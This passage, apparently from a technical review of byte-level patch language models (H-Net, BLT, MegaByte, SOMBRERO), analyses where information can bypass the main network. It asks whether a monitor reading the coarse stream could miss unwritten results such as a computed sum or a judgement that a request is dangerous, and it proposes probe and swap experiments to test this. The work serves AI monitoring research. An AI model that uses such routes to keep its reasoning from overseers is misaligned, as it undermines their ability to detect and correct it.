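| 4.8 bytes | 0.208 | 1.013 | 0.0004 |
| 6 bytes (target) | 0.167 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 bytes | 0.083 | 1.05 | 0.0015 |
| Almost no boundaries | close to 0 | 1.2 | 0.006 |

The ratio loss strongly penalizes keeping every byte but barely penalizes keeping almost none. This is because F can rise 5/6 above the target but fall only 1/6 below it, and the loss curve is symmetrical around the target. A model with patches thousands of bytes long would have no higher a ratio loss than one with three-byte patches.

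The next-byte loss must therefore be what prevents extreme compression. If that loss uses natural logarithms, as usual, a penalty of 0.006 equals about 0.009 bits per byte. Giving up the main network would probably increase the next-byte loss by at least ten times that amount. Hwang and colleagues also trained MambaByte, a model with no coarse stream that runs 28 Mamba-2 layers on every byte and uses about as much computation as the smaller H-Nets. It scored 0.845 bits per byte, 0.09 higher than the one-stage H-Net's 0.755. An H-Net that almost never used its main network would have only the eight layers of its encoder and decoder, so it would probably do worse than MambaByte.

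This protection applies to the average over the training data. The ratio loss sets no maximum length for a patch, so a long stretch of text can go without a boundary if the small networks predict it well enough and other stretches have more boundaries to compensate.

Nor does the ratio loss determine *which* bytes start a patch. F changes in jumps, so the gradient has to pass through G:

∂L / ∂G = N / (N − 1) × (N × F − 1).

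For N = 6, this is 6 when every byte starts a patch, 0 at the target and −1.2 when there are no boundaries. It therefore pushes the average score down when there are too many patches and, more weakly, up when there are too few. The push is the same for every byte's score. The next-byte loss determines which bytes start patches, and its gradient reaches the scores through smoothing and the straight-through estimator.

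The two one-stage H-Nets were trained with a target of six bytes per patch but averaged 4.8 and 4.7, close to the 4.6 bytes per token of the GPT-2 tokenizer in the comparison model. The penalty for missing the target was probably too small to prevent this. As the table shows, an average of 4.8 bytes adds less than 0.0005 to the training loss, which a tiny improvement in prediction from the extra main-network steps is enough to offset.

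Another possible explanation is that the ratio loss can fall below 1 when the share of boundaries is above the target and the average score is below it. Suppose 20% of the bytes start patches with a score of 0.6 each, and all other bytes have a score of 0.02. Then G is 0.136 and the loss is about 0.993, slightly lower than the loss of 1 for hitting the target exactly. Hwang and colleagues saw values below 1 during training, so some of the extra boundaries may not have raised the loss. They report that the ratio loss still guides compression effectively in practice. The models did avoid both extremes, but the loss does not let an operator set the patch length precisely.

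### Two stages

H-Net's main network can itself be an H-Net. In the two-stage version, the first router groups bytes into patches. A second encoder processes the resulting vectors, and a second router compares neighbouring ones and groups them again. The largest network runs only on the vectors that the second router keeps. A second decoder and then the byte-level decoder restore the sequence to its original length.

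The second stage can place a boundary only where the first stage already has one. Each vector that reaches the largest network still sits at the start of its group, and the encoders at both stages work from left to right. The vector can therefore contain information about the text up to and including the first byte of its group, but nothing from the rest of the group, even if that covers several words. A monitor can read the first coarse stream, which is more detailed, or the second, which passes through the part of the model with the most parameters.

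Both stages had a target ratio of three, which should give nine bytes per vector in the largest network. The actual averages on English were 7.0 and 6.9 bytes at the two model sizes. Separate models trained on Chinese and on code, with the same targets, averaged 5.8 and 7.2 bytes. The averages differ clearly between languages, although Hwang and colleagues say H-Net can keep to a target ratio whatever the data. They vary less than with boundaries at space-like bytes, which gave 3.4 bytes per patch on Chinese and 8.0 on code.

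The second stage improved prediction. With computation held roughly equal, bits per byte on English fell from 0.755 to 0.743 for the smaller models and from 0.728 to 0.715 for the larger ones. The token-based transformers scored 0.756 and 0.730. The smaller two-stage H-Net did as well, on average across seven benchmarks, as the larger token model, which has 1.3 billion parameters.

### The case against an outside entropy model

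Hwang and colleagues prefer a learned router to entropy patching partly because of the two-stage design. An entropy calculation needs a fixed list of possible next items, but the vectors in a coarse stream can take infinitely many values. An entropy model could therefore place the first set of boundaries but not a second set over the coarse stream. Cosine similarity works on any vectors, so the same router can be used at every stage.

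"Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling" also objects to tuning an entropy threshold, since one that suits English prose may not suit code or DNA. H-Net also requires choosing a target compression ratio, but its router can adapt to the data as it learns. The paper's more basic objection is that the entropy model is trained separately, so it gets no training signal about which boundaries would help the main network.

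These arguments are plausible, but the H-Net paper does not test them against BLT, which Hwang and colleagues considered too complex to set up and control. They instead compared H-Net with models that place boundaries at space-like bytes, which they believe are competitive with entropy patching on English. The strongest of these models shares H-Net's other improvements, and the one-stage router brought no clear gain over it on English. Both scored 0.755 at the smaller size, and at the larger size the space rule scored 0.726 and the router 0.728 (lower is better). On Chinese, which has no spaces between words, the two-stage H-Net scored 0.703 and the space rule 0.748, but some of that difference may come from the second stage rather than from learning the boundaries.

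Nawrot and colleagues' earlier version was unstable because it made boundary decisions partly at random, with noise added during training so that the model could try different patchings. The noise needed careful tuning and made the gradients vary a lot from one update to the next. H-Net avoids the randomness, and its developers saw no instability in models that used as much computation as a token model with 1.3 billion parameters, though they caution that larger models may bring new problems. Goomba Lab writes in its post that "we still don't completely understand how a lot of things work" and predicts that someone will eventually find a simpler and better router.

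The number of patches also varies from text to text, so the software has to pack sequences of different lengths together, and a batch with too many patches can run out of memory. Hwang and colleagues estimate that their implementation may take up to twice as long to train as a model without patches. *Implementing H-Net*, an independent walk-through of the method with simplified code, describes this as possibly the biggest drawback, since two models that use the same number of arithmetic operations can still take different amounts of time to run. Goomba Lab expects better engineering to close much of the gap.

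Developers can also train H-Net's router, unlike BLT's entropy model, towards boundaries of their choice while training the rest of the network. In the H-Net built around Llama 3.2 3B, they added a loss that trained the router to start a patch at the first byte of every Llama token. The router classified more than 99.5% of positions correctly. Starting patches only at spaces would have been correct at less than 95% of positions, so the router had also learned some of the boundaries inside words.

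The router could not have learned all of the tokenizer's boundaries. Llama 3's tokenizer splits " distill" into " dist" and "ill" but keeps " distinct" as a single token. When the router reaches the second "i", the text so far is identical in both words, and only the next letter shows whether a token starts there. Developers who wanted more predictable boundaries for a monitor could use the same kind of training to teach the router a different rule, provided that rule depends only on text the model has already processed. Even then, the router would be imitating the rule and might not follow it on unfamiliar text.

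## What it means for information to miss the coarse stream

A boundary rule determines which bytes share a patch vector, but not what the vector contains. "Information misses the coarse stream" could mean any of four things, and each matters to a monitor in a different way.

Suppose a patch-based model receives the prompt "Ann has 3 dogs and 4 cats. Does she have more than ten pets?" and answers "No". It may have first worked out that she has seven, although it never writes that number.

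In the mildest case, the "3" shares a main-network step with " dogs" instead of having its own. Patches average 4.5 bytes in BLT and 4.8 in the smaller one-stage H-Net, so nearly four bytes in five have no step of their own. In MegaByte with eight-byte patches, seven in eight have none. Letters inside a token share steps in the same way, so this alone does not make a patch-based model harder to monitor than a token model.

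Saying that content is lost is a much stronger claim. It means that no reader, however powerful, could tell from the coarse vectors whether Ann has three dogs or five.

Unreadable content is present in the coarse vectors, but in a form that the monitor's probe cannot extract. A different probe might succeed.

In a bypass, the encoder and decoder together compute a result that affects the output through the byte-level path. The main network may receive every word about Ann's pets without computing the total.

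It also matters whether the information is in the text. A monitor already has the prompt and anything the model writes, so an ordinary text classifier can still find the "3" if it is missing from the coarse stream. But the total of seven exists only in the model's internal vectors. A judgement that a request is dangerous, or a plan for a later paragraph, would also exist only there if the model never put it into words. If an unwritten result bypasses the main network, a monitor on the coarse stream may be unable to detect it.

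### When content is lost

In all three models the coarse stream lags behind the text, so it is always missing the newest bytes. The coarse vectors may still predict those bytes, as when the question about the Magic Flute makes "Mozart" likely before any of its letters have entered the stream. But the vectors cannot contain whatever is unexpected about the new bytes. A later patch adds those bytes to the stream, so only the end of a text never enters it.

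The input to MegaByte's main network preserves every byte of a completed patch. The model looks up a vector for each byte and joins these vectors end to end. In one configuration, the main network's vectors have 2,048 numbers and each patch has eight bytes, so each byte gets 256 numbers. Anyone with the lookup table can recover the text exactly, as long as different byte values have different vectors.

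BLT and H-Net have no such guarantee. BLT's max pooling gives (2, 3) for the byte vectors (2, 0), (1, 3) and (0, 1), and still gives (2, 3) if the last vector changes to (1, 2). The cross-attention that follows will often reflect the change, but it takes a weighted average, which can also be the same for different inputs. H-Net keeps a single encoder vector per patch, so a detail of earlier text survives only if the encoder still carries it at the next boundary.

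Lack of space is unlikely to be the reason for a loss, though. In the smaller one-stage H-Net, which Hwang and colleagues matched in computation to a token model with 760 million parameters, the text can affect 1,024 of the numbers in each vector that enters the main network. If each number has 16 bits, that makes

1,024 × 16 = 16,384 bits.

The raw text of an average patch takes only

4.8 × 8 = 38.4 bits,

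so the vector has about 427 times as much room as it needs. Much of that room is unusable in practice, because many bit patterns never occur and later layers cannot reliably distinguish tiny differences. But even one dependable bit per number would be enough for 128 bytes of raw text.

Text is also compressible. At H-Net's 0.755 bits per byte, a full 8,192-byte training sequence comes to about 6,200 bits, less than the nominal capacity of one vector. This is a limit in principle that a probe could not reach, because unpacking the text would take a predictor as good as H-Net itself. An unwritten result can be far smaller, since any whole number below 100 fits into seven bits.

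BLT's patch vectors also have spare capacity. In the 1-billion-parameter version, each vector has 2,048 numbers, or 32,768 bits at the same precision, while the 17-byte patch "eorge R.R. Martin" needs only 136 bits. A patch would have to be longer than 4,096 bytes to exceed the nominal capacity, and entropy patching makes patches that long only where the text is very predictable and therefore compresses well.

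So if a completed patch loses content, it is probably because keeping that content did not help the model predict bytes. The calculation cannot show which details survive. To find out, researchers would have to train a strong network to reconstruct the text, or an intermediate result, from the coarse vectors. As with any probe, a failure would be harder to interpret than a success.

### Present but unreadable

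A simple probe can miss information even when the vector contains all of it. For example, a vector might hold two numbers. The first, a, is 1 if the user asked for an answer in English and 0 if not. The second, b, is 1 if the model is about to answer in English and 0 if not. The monitor should flag a mismatch, where exactly one of the two numbers is 1.

A probe that uses a weighted sum, w₁a + w₂b + c, would need a positive result for a mismatch and a negative one otherwise. The two mismatches require

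w₁ + c > 0 and w₂ + c > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0.

The two matches require

c < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + c < 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c < 0.

Both cannot hold, so no choice of weights works. A probe with one extra layer solves the problem easily.

Information theory has a measure for this, called usable information or V-information, where V stands for the family of probes that the reader may choose from:

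usable information = (lowest average surprisal without the vector) − (lowest average surprisal with the vector).

Both terms use the best probe in the family. If all four combinations of a and b are equally likely, the probability of a mismatch without the vector is one half, so the first term is 1 bit. The second term is also 1 bit for weighted sums, which leaves no usable information, but it is close to 0 for probes with an extra layer, so nearly the whole bit is usable. Ordinary Shannon information is the special case in which the family includes every possible function.

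Processing a vector can never add Shannon information about the input, but it can add usable information. If a later layer of the model computes the mismatch and stores it as a separate number, a weighted sum can then recover it.

The vectors entering MegaByte's main network are an extreme example, because they contain the complete text but only as a list of byte identities. A weighted sum could show whether the third byte is a "k", but could hardly show whether the passage is a threat, because the main network's layers have to extract that kind of meaning first. BLT's vectors have been through one encoder layer and H-Net's through four, so they may be somewhat easier to read at the entrance. In all three models, though, a probe for meaning will probably do better several layers into the main network.

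### Is the main network a bottleneck?

A bottleneck is a point that every path from the input to the output passes through. One way to test for a bottleneck is to hold all the values at a point fixed while changing the input. If the output can still change, some path bypasses that point.

A bottleneck rules out a bypass, because any result that affects the output has to go through it in some form, readable or not. In an ordinary token transformer, the vectors at all positions in any one layer together form a bottleneck.

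H-Net's main network is not a bottleneck. The decoder's input at each byte is a sum:

decoder input at byte t = copied main-network output + W × x̂ₜ.

Here x̂ₜ is the encoder's vector at that byte and W is a learned matrix. If the byte changes while the first term stays fixed, the second term changes, and the output can change too.

The model needs this second term. The first term is the same vector at every byte of the patch " barked.", so without the encoder's contribution, the decoder could count how far into the patch it was but would have no record of which letters had already appeared. Yu and colleagues give the example of a model that considers "cat" and "dog" equally likely. If it chose each letter without regard to the previous ones, it would also produce "cag" and "dot". Any model that writes several bytes per main-network step needs some way to take the latest bytes into account.

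Hwang and colleagues initialise W close to zero, so almost nothing reaches the decoder by this route at first. They found this important in earlier versions of H-Net and think it may matter less now that they also adjust the learning rates. But W can still grow during training. H-Net protects the byte-level path by normalising the encoder's output and the main network's output before adding them. Without this, the main network's output could dominate the sum, because the output of a deep network tends to grow from layer to layer.

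H-Net limits what can bypass the main network, because the coarse stream and the byte-level path both start from the encoder's output x̂ₜ at each boundary. The coarse stream's copy only has some constant numbers attached. Anything the encoder has computed by that byte is therefore also in the coarse stream, at least at the entrance. An encoder result misses the coarse stream only if it appears between boundaries and fades before the next one. The decoder's four layers come after the main network, so what they compute reaches the coarse stream only through the bytes they produce.

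BLT's byte-level path is wider than H-Net's. Pagnoni and colleagues describe a decoder that starts with the encoder's final vector for every byte and, before each of its layers, draws on the main network's output through cross-attention. BLT has no guarantee like H-Net's that the same vector also enters the coarse stream, because it pools and averages several byte vectors to make each patch vector.

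BLT's byte vectors also contain material from large lookup tables. For each byte, the encoder takes the strings of three to eight bytes that end there, finds an entry for each of them and adds the six entries to the byte's own vector:

eᵢ = xᵢ + E₃(last 3 bytes) + … + E₈(last 8 bytes).

It then divides the sum by seven. After "Mozar", the entries for "zar", "ozar" and "Mozar" can all indicate that a "t" comes next. A hash function assigns each string to one of 500,000 rows. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible eight-byte strings, so many strings share a row and the tables can store only approximate information about them.

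In a 1-billion-parameter BLT trained on 100 billion bytes, the best set of tables considerably lowered the score on a sample of the training data, from 0.850 to 0.826 bits per byte. The tables also changed where the other byte-level layers were most useful. With ten small layers, a model with the tables scored 0.844 with five before the main network and five after, and 0.822 with one before and nine after. Without the tables, the even split was slightly better, scoring 0.843 against 0.850 for the uneven one. The largest BLT accordingly has one encoder layer and six decoder layers, so most of its byte-level computation happens after the coarse stream.

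MegaByte has no encoder network, and its decoder, which Yu and colleagues call the local model, works on one patch at a time. For each byte, the decoder receives a piece of the main network's output plus a lookup vector for the previous byte. In the simplest version, earlier patches can influence the current one only through the main network's output for that patch, but bytes already written in the current patch can influence later ones through the decoder alone.

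Yu and colleagues also added cross-patch attention, which lets the local model look back at a few positions in the previous patch, so information can pass between patches without going through the coarse stream. Without this addition, the model did slightly better on scientific papers (0.678 bits per byte instead of 0.687) but worse on images (3.259 instead of 3.158).

The table compares the routes around the main network. The BLT figures are for the 8-billion-parameter model, and the MegaByte figures are for the version used on text, which has no cross-patch attention. The H-Net figures are for the smaller one-stage model. The H-Net parameter count is an estimate from the number and width of its layers.

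| Model | What reaches the decoder directly | Small networks | How far back this route extends |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLT | Encoder's vector for every byte, including table entries | 7 layers, 140 million parameters plus tables | About 3,600 bytes |
| H-Net | Encoder's vector for every byte, multiplied by W | 8 layers, about 50 million parameters | No fixed limit |
| MegaByte | Previous bytes of the same patch | 18 layers, 262 million parameters | The current patch |

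Each of BLT's seven small layers can attend to the previous 512 bytes, so information can travel at most about 7 × 512 bytes without the main network. BLT's training contexts are longer than that, so information from farther back in a long document has to go through the coarse stream. H-Net's Mamba-2 layers keep a running summary that could in principle carry a fact from the beginning of the text to the end, although Hwang and colleagues note that such layers sacrifice some retrieval precision for efficiency.

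Other designs show that the width of the byte-level path is a choice. The model in *From Characters to Tokens* (2025) encodes each patch independently, and its decoder receives only the main network's output and the earlier bytes of the current patch, much as in the simplest MegaByte. *Fast Byte Latent Transformer* (2026) describes a BLT decoder that starts from a plain lookup vector for each byte instead of the encoder's output. In that version, the encoder's results can reach the decoder only through the main network, but the decoder has its own attention layers and could recompute them from the bytes.

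If the vectors for all bytes are taken together, H-Net has two true bottlenecks, the encoder's output and the decoder's input. A monitor at the decoder's input would cover everything that arrives from both routes. But it would have to process 4.8 times as many vectors as a monitor on the coarse stream, and would still miss whatever the decoder computes afterwards.

### What the small networks can do on their own

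A path around the main network matters only if the small networks can compute something worth hiding. The byte-only MambaByte gives an idea of their limits, because it is made of the same kind of layer as H-Net's encoder and decoder. Hwang and colleagues trained MambaByte and the one-stage H-Net on the same data with almost the same computation. MambaByte scored 0.845 bits per byte and H-Net scored 0.755 (lower is better).

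The difference of 0.09 bits per byte comes to 9 bits over 100 bytes, so H-Net gives a typical passage of that length about 2⁹, or 512, times the probability that MambaByte gives it. A weakness of Mamba-2 layers does not explain the difference, because a byte-level transformer that used more than twice as much computation also scored 0.845.

H-Net's encoder and decoder have far fewer layers than MambaByte and roughly a quarter of its 190 million parameters, so on their own they would very probably do even worse than MambaByte. H-Net must therefore get a large part of its advantage from the coarse stream.

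This limits the average usefulness of the byte-level path, but a particular result could still bypass the coarse stream. Bits per byte averages over all the text, and a judgement that matters for monitoring may have little effect on it. A byte-only model can also make some judgements correctly. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge with two options per question, MambaByte scored 66.2% and H-Net 71.0%. MambaByte's improvement over the 50% expected from guessing was about three quarters of H-Net's. On HellaSwag, which has four options, MambaByte scored 42.0% and H-Net 55.5%, so MambaByte's improvement over the 25% expected from guessing was a little over half of H-Net's. H-Net's small networks are weaker than MambaByte, so these results are a generous estimate of what those networks could do alone.

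In H-Net, however, the decoder can combine the main network's output with the latest bytes to complete a calculation that the main network has only prepared. In the example with Ann's pets, the coarse stream might contain the numbers three and four, and the decoder might add them. A monitor would then find both numbers but not their sum. We can't learn from MambaByte how often this happens, because it has no main network.

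Yu and colleagues made a more direct comparison by retraining MegaByte without its main network. They kept the data and total compute the same, and also tested a version without cross-patch attention. The scores are in bits per byte.

| Version of MegaByte | Scientific papers | Audio | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.687 | 3.477 | 3.158 |
| Without the main network | 1.373 | 3.659 | 3.181 |
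| Without cross-patch attention | 0.678 | 3.481 | 3.259 |

Removing the main network doubled the score on text, where higher is worse. Yu and colleagues conclude that both the main network and the local model are crucial. This conclusion is convincing for text, but on images removing the main network raised the score by only 0.023, and removing cross-patch attention did more harm. The local model could do nearly all of the predicting on those images by itself.

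Patch length may explain part of this. In the main experiments, patches had 8 bytes for text, 32 for audio and 192 for images, so the local model had far more bytes to work with on images. If patch length does matter, long patches would also make a bypass easier in a language model. But the three kinds of data differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of patch length. The text result is also hard to interpret because removing the main network deprives MegaByte of most of its context as well as most of its depth, whereas H-Net's decoder would still keep a running summary of the earlier text.

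MegaByte's predictions also get worse towards the end of each patch. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the growing reliance on the weaker local model. They reduced the problem by running the whole model twice, with the patches shifted by half their length, and keeping only the predictions from the first half of each patch. The score on books improved from 0.908 to 0.893. Information would therefore probably be more likely to bypass the coarse stream near the end of a patch.

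### Testing a trained model

Training a model without its main network shows what the small networks can learn to do alone, but not what they do in a complete model, where they have learned to rely on the main network. Finding that out requires intervening in a trained model, and nobody seems to have published such an intervention on the coarse stream of BLT or H-Net.

The closest experiment uses a byte-level transformer without a separate encoder, main network and decoder. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) first had a 1-billion-parameter model copy short strings of English words. In the middle layers, its attention concentrated on a few positions near the ends of words, and several consecutive letters drew on the same position. This happened even when the strings had no spaces. The model had apparently learned to collect local information at a few positions, much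 as H-Net does by design.

They then made some of the layers work on a coarse stream. Following BLT, they used a small byte-level model to divide the text into spans, which shortened the sequence about fourfold. They averaged the vectors in each span, ran a block of layers on the averages, and passed the results back to the individual bytes, without changing the model's weights. Performance on the test tasks fell sharply when the block began early in the network, but recovered when it began around layer 17 or later. It stayed close to normal when layers 21 to 27 of the 28 worked only on averages.

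Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that a byte-level transformer develops its own division into local and global processing. The result suggests that late computation can run on one vector per span. But by layer 21 the model has already done most of its computation on individual bytes, whereas BLT has only one layer before its main network. The byte-level vectors from before the block also remained available after it, so some information could have bypassed the block. The experiment also did not include a probe for any particular result.

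The same treatment badly damaged a token-based transformer in nearly every range of layers. Wang and colleagues conclude that tolerance for a coarse stage is a property of byte-level models. Span length may partly explain the difference. If each span in the token-based model also combined about four tokens, it would cover roughly four times as much text as a span of four bytes.

H-Net is the easier model to test directly, because its decoder input is a sum of two separate terms and Hwang and colleagues have released trained models. This structure suits a method used on language models that run an attention component and a state-space component (such as Mamba-2) side by side and add their outputs. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) sets one component's output to zero, leaves the other in place, and compares the damage with that from matched random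 interventions. Researchers could do the same in H-Net with the main network's output and then with the byte-level path.

Setting a term to zero gives the decoder a kind of input it never received in training, so it may fail simply because the input is unfamiliar. Replacing the main network's output with its average, or with the output for an unrelated text, would be a milder intervention. Even then, a large drop in performance would show only that the decoder needs the coarse stream for something.

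A more informative test would swap the main network's output between two prompts. Researchers could use two prompts of equal length that ask whether Ann has more than ten pets, one giving her 3 dogs and 4 cats and the other 8 dogs and 4 cats. The correct answers are "No" and "Yes", and neither contains the total. After checking that the router places the same boundaries in both prompts, they would run the decoder with the main network's output from the first prompt and the encoder's output from the second. An answer of "No" would mean that the deciding information came through the main network, while "Yes" would mean that it came through the byte-level path. Because a model may be biased toward one answer, the researchers would also need to run the reverse swap and repeat the test with many prompts. They would need a task that a model of this size can do reliably.

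The swap would show which route the deciding information took, but not where the model added the numbers. To find that out, researchers could train probes of increasing power to read the total from the encoder's output, from several layers of the main network, and from the decoder. If a powerful probe can read the total from the main network but a weighted sum cannot, the total is there but a simple monitor cannot read it. If probes can read only the two separate numbers from the main network but can read the total from the decoder, the decoder added them. A powerful probe might learn to add the numbers itself, so the researchers would have to check that it fails on a network with random weights, or on vectors from the same prompts taken before the model could have computed the total.

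The same tests would work on BLT, but they would take more care. Its decoder uses the main network's output before each of its six layers, so a swap would have to replace that output all six times. The two prompts would also need the same patch boundaries, which researchers could ensure by supplying the patch lengths.

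## Which bytes get a step of the main network

A byte can carry an important result even when it is easy to predict what kind of byte it will be. Suppose a model is adding up Ann's pets and has written "3 + 4 =". A digit will almost certainly come next, but the model has to add to find out which one. Later it may reach the space after "Ann took them to the", where many words would fit and the choice hardly matters for monitoring.

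Entropy patching ranks these two positions in the wrong order for that purpose. If the ten digits are equally likely at the total, the entropy there is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. If 26 letters are equally likely to start the next word, it is log₂ 26 ≈ 4.70 bits. With a threshold of 4 bits, a patch starts at the word but not at the total. BLT then has to write the "7" using an older output of the main network and whatever the small networks can add. Boundary placement therefore affects both what the model can work out and where a monitor might find the result.

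### H-Net's boundaries on sample text

Hwang and colleagues printed a short English passage with H-Net's boundaries marked. The one-stage model puts most of them at spaces and other space-like bytes, much as SpaceByte does, although its training includes no rule about spaces. This is consistent with the learned router and the space rule scoring nearly the same on English.

In the two-stage model, the first stage marks spaces and the first few characters of each word. Hwang and colleagues suggest that this helps because the rest of a word is easy to predict once its beginning is known. The second stage keeps fewer positions and often groups several words ("the backbone", "such as") or the characters of a numbering like "(ii)", so the largest network takes one step for the whole group.

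Hwang and colleagues also removed the spaces from the passage. The router often still placed a boundary between two words, so it must use more than the spaces. All of this evidence comes from pictures of sample text, though. They did not count how often boundaries fall at spaces, or how many word breaks the router still marks without them.

### Measuring whether boundaries fall at hard bytes

Neitemeier and colleagues proposed a number to replace this kind of inspection. In H-Net, the main network's output for a new patch first helps to predict the byte after the boundary, so they look at the surprisal of that byte. Boundary enrichment is

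B = (mean next-byte surprisal at boundaries) / (mean next-byte surprisal at all positions).

Suppose ten bytes have a total surprisal of 10 bits, an average of 1 bit each. Two of the positions are boundaries, and the bytes after them have surprisals of 4 and 2 bits. Their mean is 3 bits, three times the overall average, so B = 3. If B were 1, the bytes after boundaries would be no harder to predict than the rest, on average.

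Dividing B by the average patch length gives the share of all surprisal that falls directly after a boundary. In the example, B is 3 and patches average five bytes, so the share is 3 / 5 = 60%, which matches the 6 bits out of 10. Because the share can't exceed 100%, B can't exceed 5 when patches average five bytes.

A value slightly above 1 could arise by chance, so Neitemeier and colleagues compare it with shifted boundaries. They slide the whole boundary pattern along the text and wrap it around at the end. Boundaries at bytes 1, 4 and 8 of a 14-byte text, shifted by five, move to bytes 6, 9 and 13. The number of boundaries and the distances between them stay the same, but any connection with the text is lost. Many such shifts give a mean and a standard deviation for B, from which they calculate

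Z = (B − mean under shifting) / (standard deviation under shifting).

The models had about 1 billion parameters and were trained on 839 billion bytes of English, German, program code and mathematical text, with a target of five bytes per patch. With H-Net's original weight of 0.03 on the ratio loss, patches averaged 3.95 bytes. Raising the weight to 1 brought the average to 4.97, which supports the explanation that the original weight was too low to enforce the target.

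A model with a boundary at every fifth byte had an enrichment of 1.00 and predicted much worse than the others. H-Net reached 1.19 with a Z above 30, so the link between its boundaries and hard bytes is real but small. SOMBRERO, the paper's modified H-Net, reached 3.04. The last column below is B divided by the average patch length.

| Model | Bits per byte | Enrichment | Surprisal directly after boundaries |
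|---|---|---|---|
| H-Net | 0.6701 | 1.19 | 24% |
| H-Net with steering loss | 0.6640 | 2.77 | 56% |
| H-Net with byte-level smoothing | 0.6571 | 2.61 | 52% |
| SOMBRERO | 0.6568 | 3.04 | 61% |
| H-Net, larger | 0.6126 | 2.00 | 44% |
| SOMBRERO, larger | 0.6128 | 3.13 | 68% |

The measure takes surprisal from the model under study, after the main network has already helped predict the byte that follows the boundary. A step that makes that byte much easier to predict therefore lowers the enrichment of a well-placed boundary. Each model's values also depend on its own predictions, so small differences between models mean little.

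### Steering boundaries towards hard bytes

SOMBRERO adds a loss that pulls the router's score towards the difficulty of the next byte. If pₜ is the score at position t and Pₜ₊₁ is the probability the model gave to the byte that actually came next, the steering loss is

(1 − Pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)².

If the model gave the next byte a probability of only 0.05, the target for the score is 0.95. A score of 0.1 then gives a loss of 0.85² = 0.72, and training pushes the score up. If the probability was 0.98, the target is 0.02 and the same score gives a loss of only 0.0064. Training treats Pₜ₊₁ as a constant, so the model cannot reduce this loss by making its predictions worse. The loss has a weight of 0.01 in the final model.

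At run time the router must set its score before the next byte is known. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the score with the lowest average steering loss is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible next bytes. For ten equally likely digits that is 1 − 10 × 0.1² = 0.90, and for 26 equally likely letters it is 0.96. Both are far above 0.5, the usual cut-off for a boundary, so the steering loss alone would place a boundary before the total that follows "3 + 4 =" as well as before the unknown word. The ratio loss limits how many such positions can be boundaries, and Neitemeier and colleagues did not test which ones it excludes.

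SOMBRERO's other main change is to the order of smoothing. H-Net blends the main network's outputs patch by patch and then copies the result to the bytes, so only the scores at boundaries affect the blend. SOMBRERO copies first and then blends from one byte to the next, so every byte's score affects the blend and gets a gradient from it. Neitemeier and colleagues argue that H-Net's order can lead to too few boundaries early in training, because the main network's outputs are still mostly noise, averaging over many patches helps, and lower boundary scores give more averaging.

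Most of the improvement in prediction came from the new smoothing. Adding only the smoothing to H-Net lowered the score by 0.013 bits per byte, while adding only the steering loss lowered it by 0.006. H-Net with the steering loss has higher enrichment than H-Net with the new smoothing but predicts worse. Placing more boundaries at hard bytes can therefore help, but enrichment alone does not determine how well a model predicts.

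The larger models, which have 2.19 billion parameters and use three times as much computation per byte, make this clearer. H-Net and SOMBRERO predict equally well at this size, although H-Net's enrichment is 2.0 and SOMBRERO's is 3.1. On eight benchmarks, four in English and four in German, H-Net averaged 47.3% and SOMBRERO 46.3%. Neitemeier and colleagues suspect that stronger encoders and decoders make it less important where the main network takes its steps.

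Equal scores can accompany quite different patches, as with BLT's two entropy rules. H-Net's enrichment also rose from 1.2 to 2.0 as the model got larger, without any steering, so a boundary pattern found in a small model may not carry over to a larger one of the same design.

### Computed results that entropy patching skips

Enrichment is an average, so it cannot show whether a particular kind of important byte gets a step. In *Easy to anticipate, hard to compute*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) directly tested one kind, the results of calculations in worked solutions to school maths problems. He changed the patch boundaries of the released 1-billion-parameter BLT model without retraining it.

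The test set had 294 GSM8K problems containing 796 computed results, which are numbers right after an equals sign. The model received the correct text up to each number. Vera Zúñiga counted a result as right if every byte was the model's top prediction, and as covered if a patch started at its first byte. In BLT, such a boundary makes the main network take a step just before the number. He scored the final answers the same way.

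At the model's default threshold, patches start at 79% of the results. Raising the threshold until only about 10% of bytes started a patch reduced that share to 16%, and accuracy also fell.

| Boundary rule | Bytes that start a patch | Results covered | Results right | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, default threshold | 25.5% | 79% | 76.8% | 73.5% |
| Entropy, 15% budget | 15.7% | 48% | 47.0% | 65.0% |
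| Entropy, 10% budget | 10.6% | 16% | 19.0% | 51.4% |
| After every "=", rest by entropy | 10.6% | 100% | 51.8% | 60.5% |
| Boundary dependence | 10.0% | 100% | 67.8% | 4.8% |
| Entropy plus boundary dependence | 10.5% | 100% | 67.1% | 62.9% |

Forcing a boundary after every equals sign raised accuracy on these sums from 19.0% to 51.8% with the same number of patches, so many of the model's errors had come from where its own rule placed the boundaries.

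Vera Zúñiga tried to find such positions without marking them by hand, using a rule called boundary dependence. It estimates how much the model's loss depends on having a boundary at a given position. He ran BLT on 400 training problems twice, once with the default boundaries and once with the 10% entropy boundaries. For each position, he calculated how much higher the average loss over that byte and the next three was with the 10% boundaries. He then averaged these increases over all positions with the same two preceding bytes and stored the averages in a table. The mean increase was 0.88 nats after an equals sign, compared with 0.13 overall. When the model runs, the rule looks up the last two bytes in the table and starts a patch if the stored value is high enough.

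The table beats a boundary after every equals sign, even though both cover all the results, because it also places boundaries at the numbers and operators that go into the calculation. Getting a sum right seems to require main-network steps at the inputs as well as at the result. But the table depends heavily on the format. Used alone, it got only 4.8% of final answers right, because they follow the words "The final answer is", which don't look like arithmetic.

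A model trained with few patches might learn to manage without the missing steps. To test this, Vera Zúñiga used the 10% boundaries to train small add-on matrices for BLT's main network and for the part of the decoder that uses its output. Accuracy rose to 32.9% with entropy boundaries and to 72.7% with the combined rule, so the gap remained about 40 points. The models adapted to entropy boundaries did better with the combined rule (66.2%), though they had never trained on it. An unfamiliar layout therefore can't be the main reason for the low scores.

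He also trained byte-level models from scratch with a 10% budget. At 54 million parameters, entropy boundaries got 13.9% of the results right and boundary dependence got 35.9%. With a slightly different training recipe, the scores were 20.7% and 35.1%, but the uncertainty was large enough that the true difference could be zero. At 1 million parameters there was no detectable difference. He originally claimed that the gap grows with model size, but withdrew this in the revised paper because the larger models had also seen more data.

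### How a cue hides the number after it

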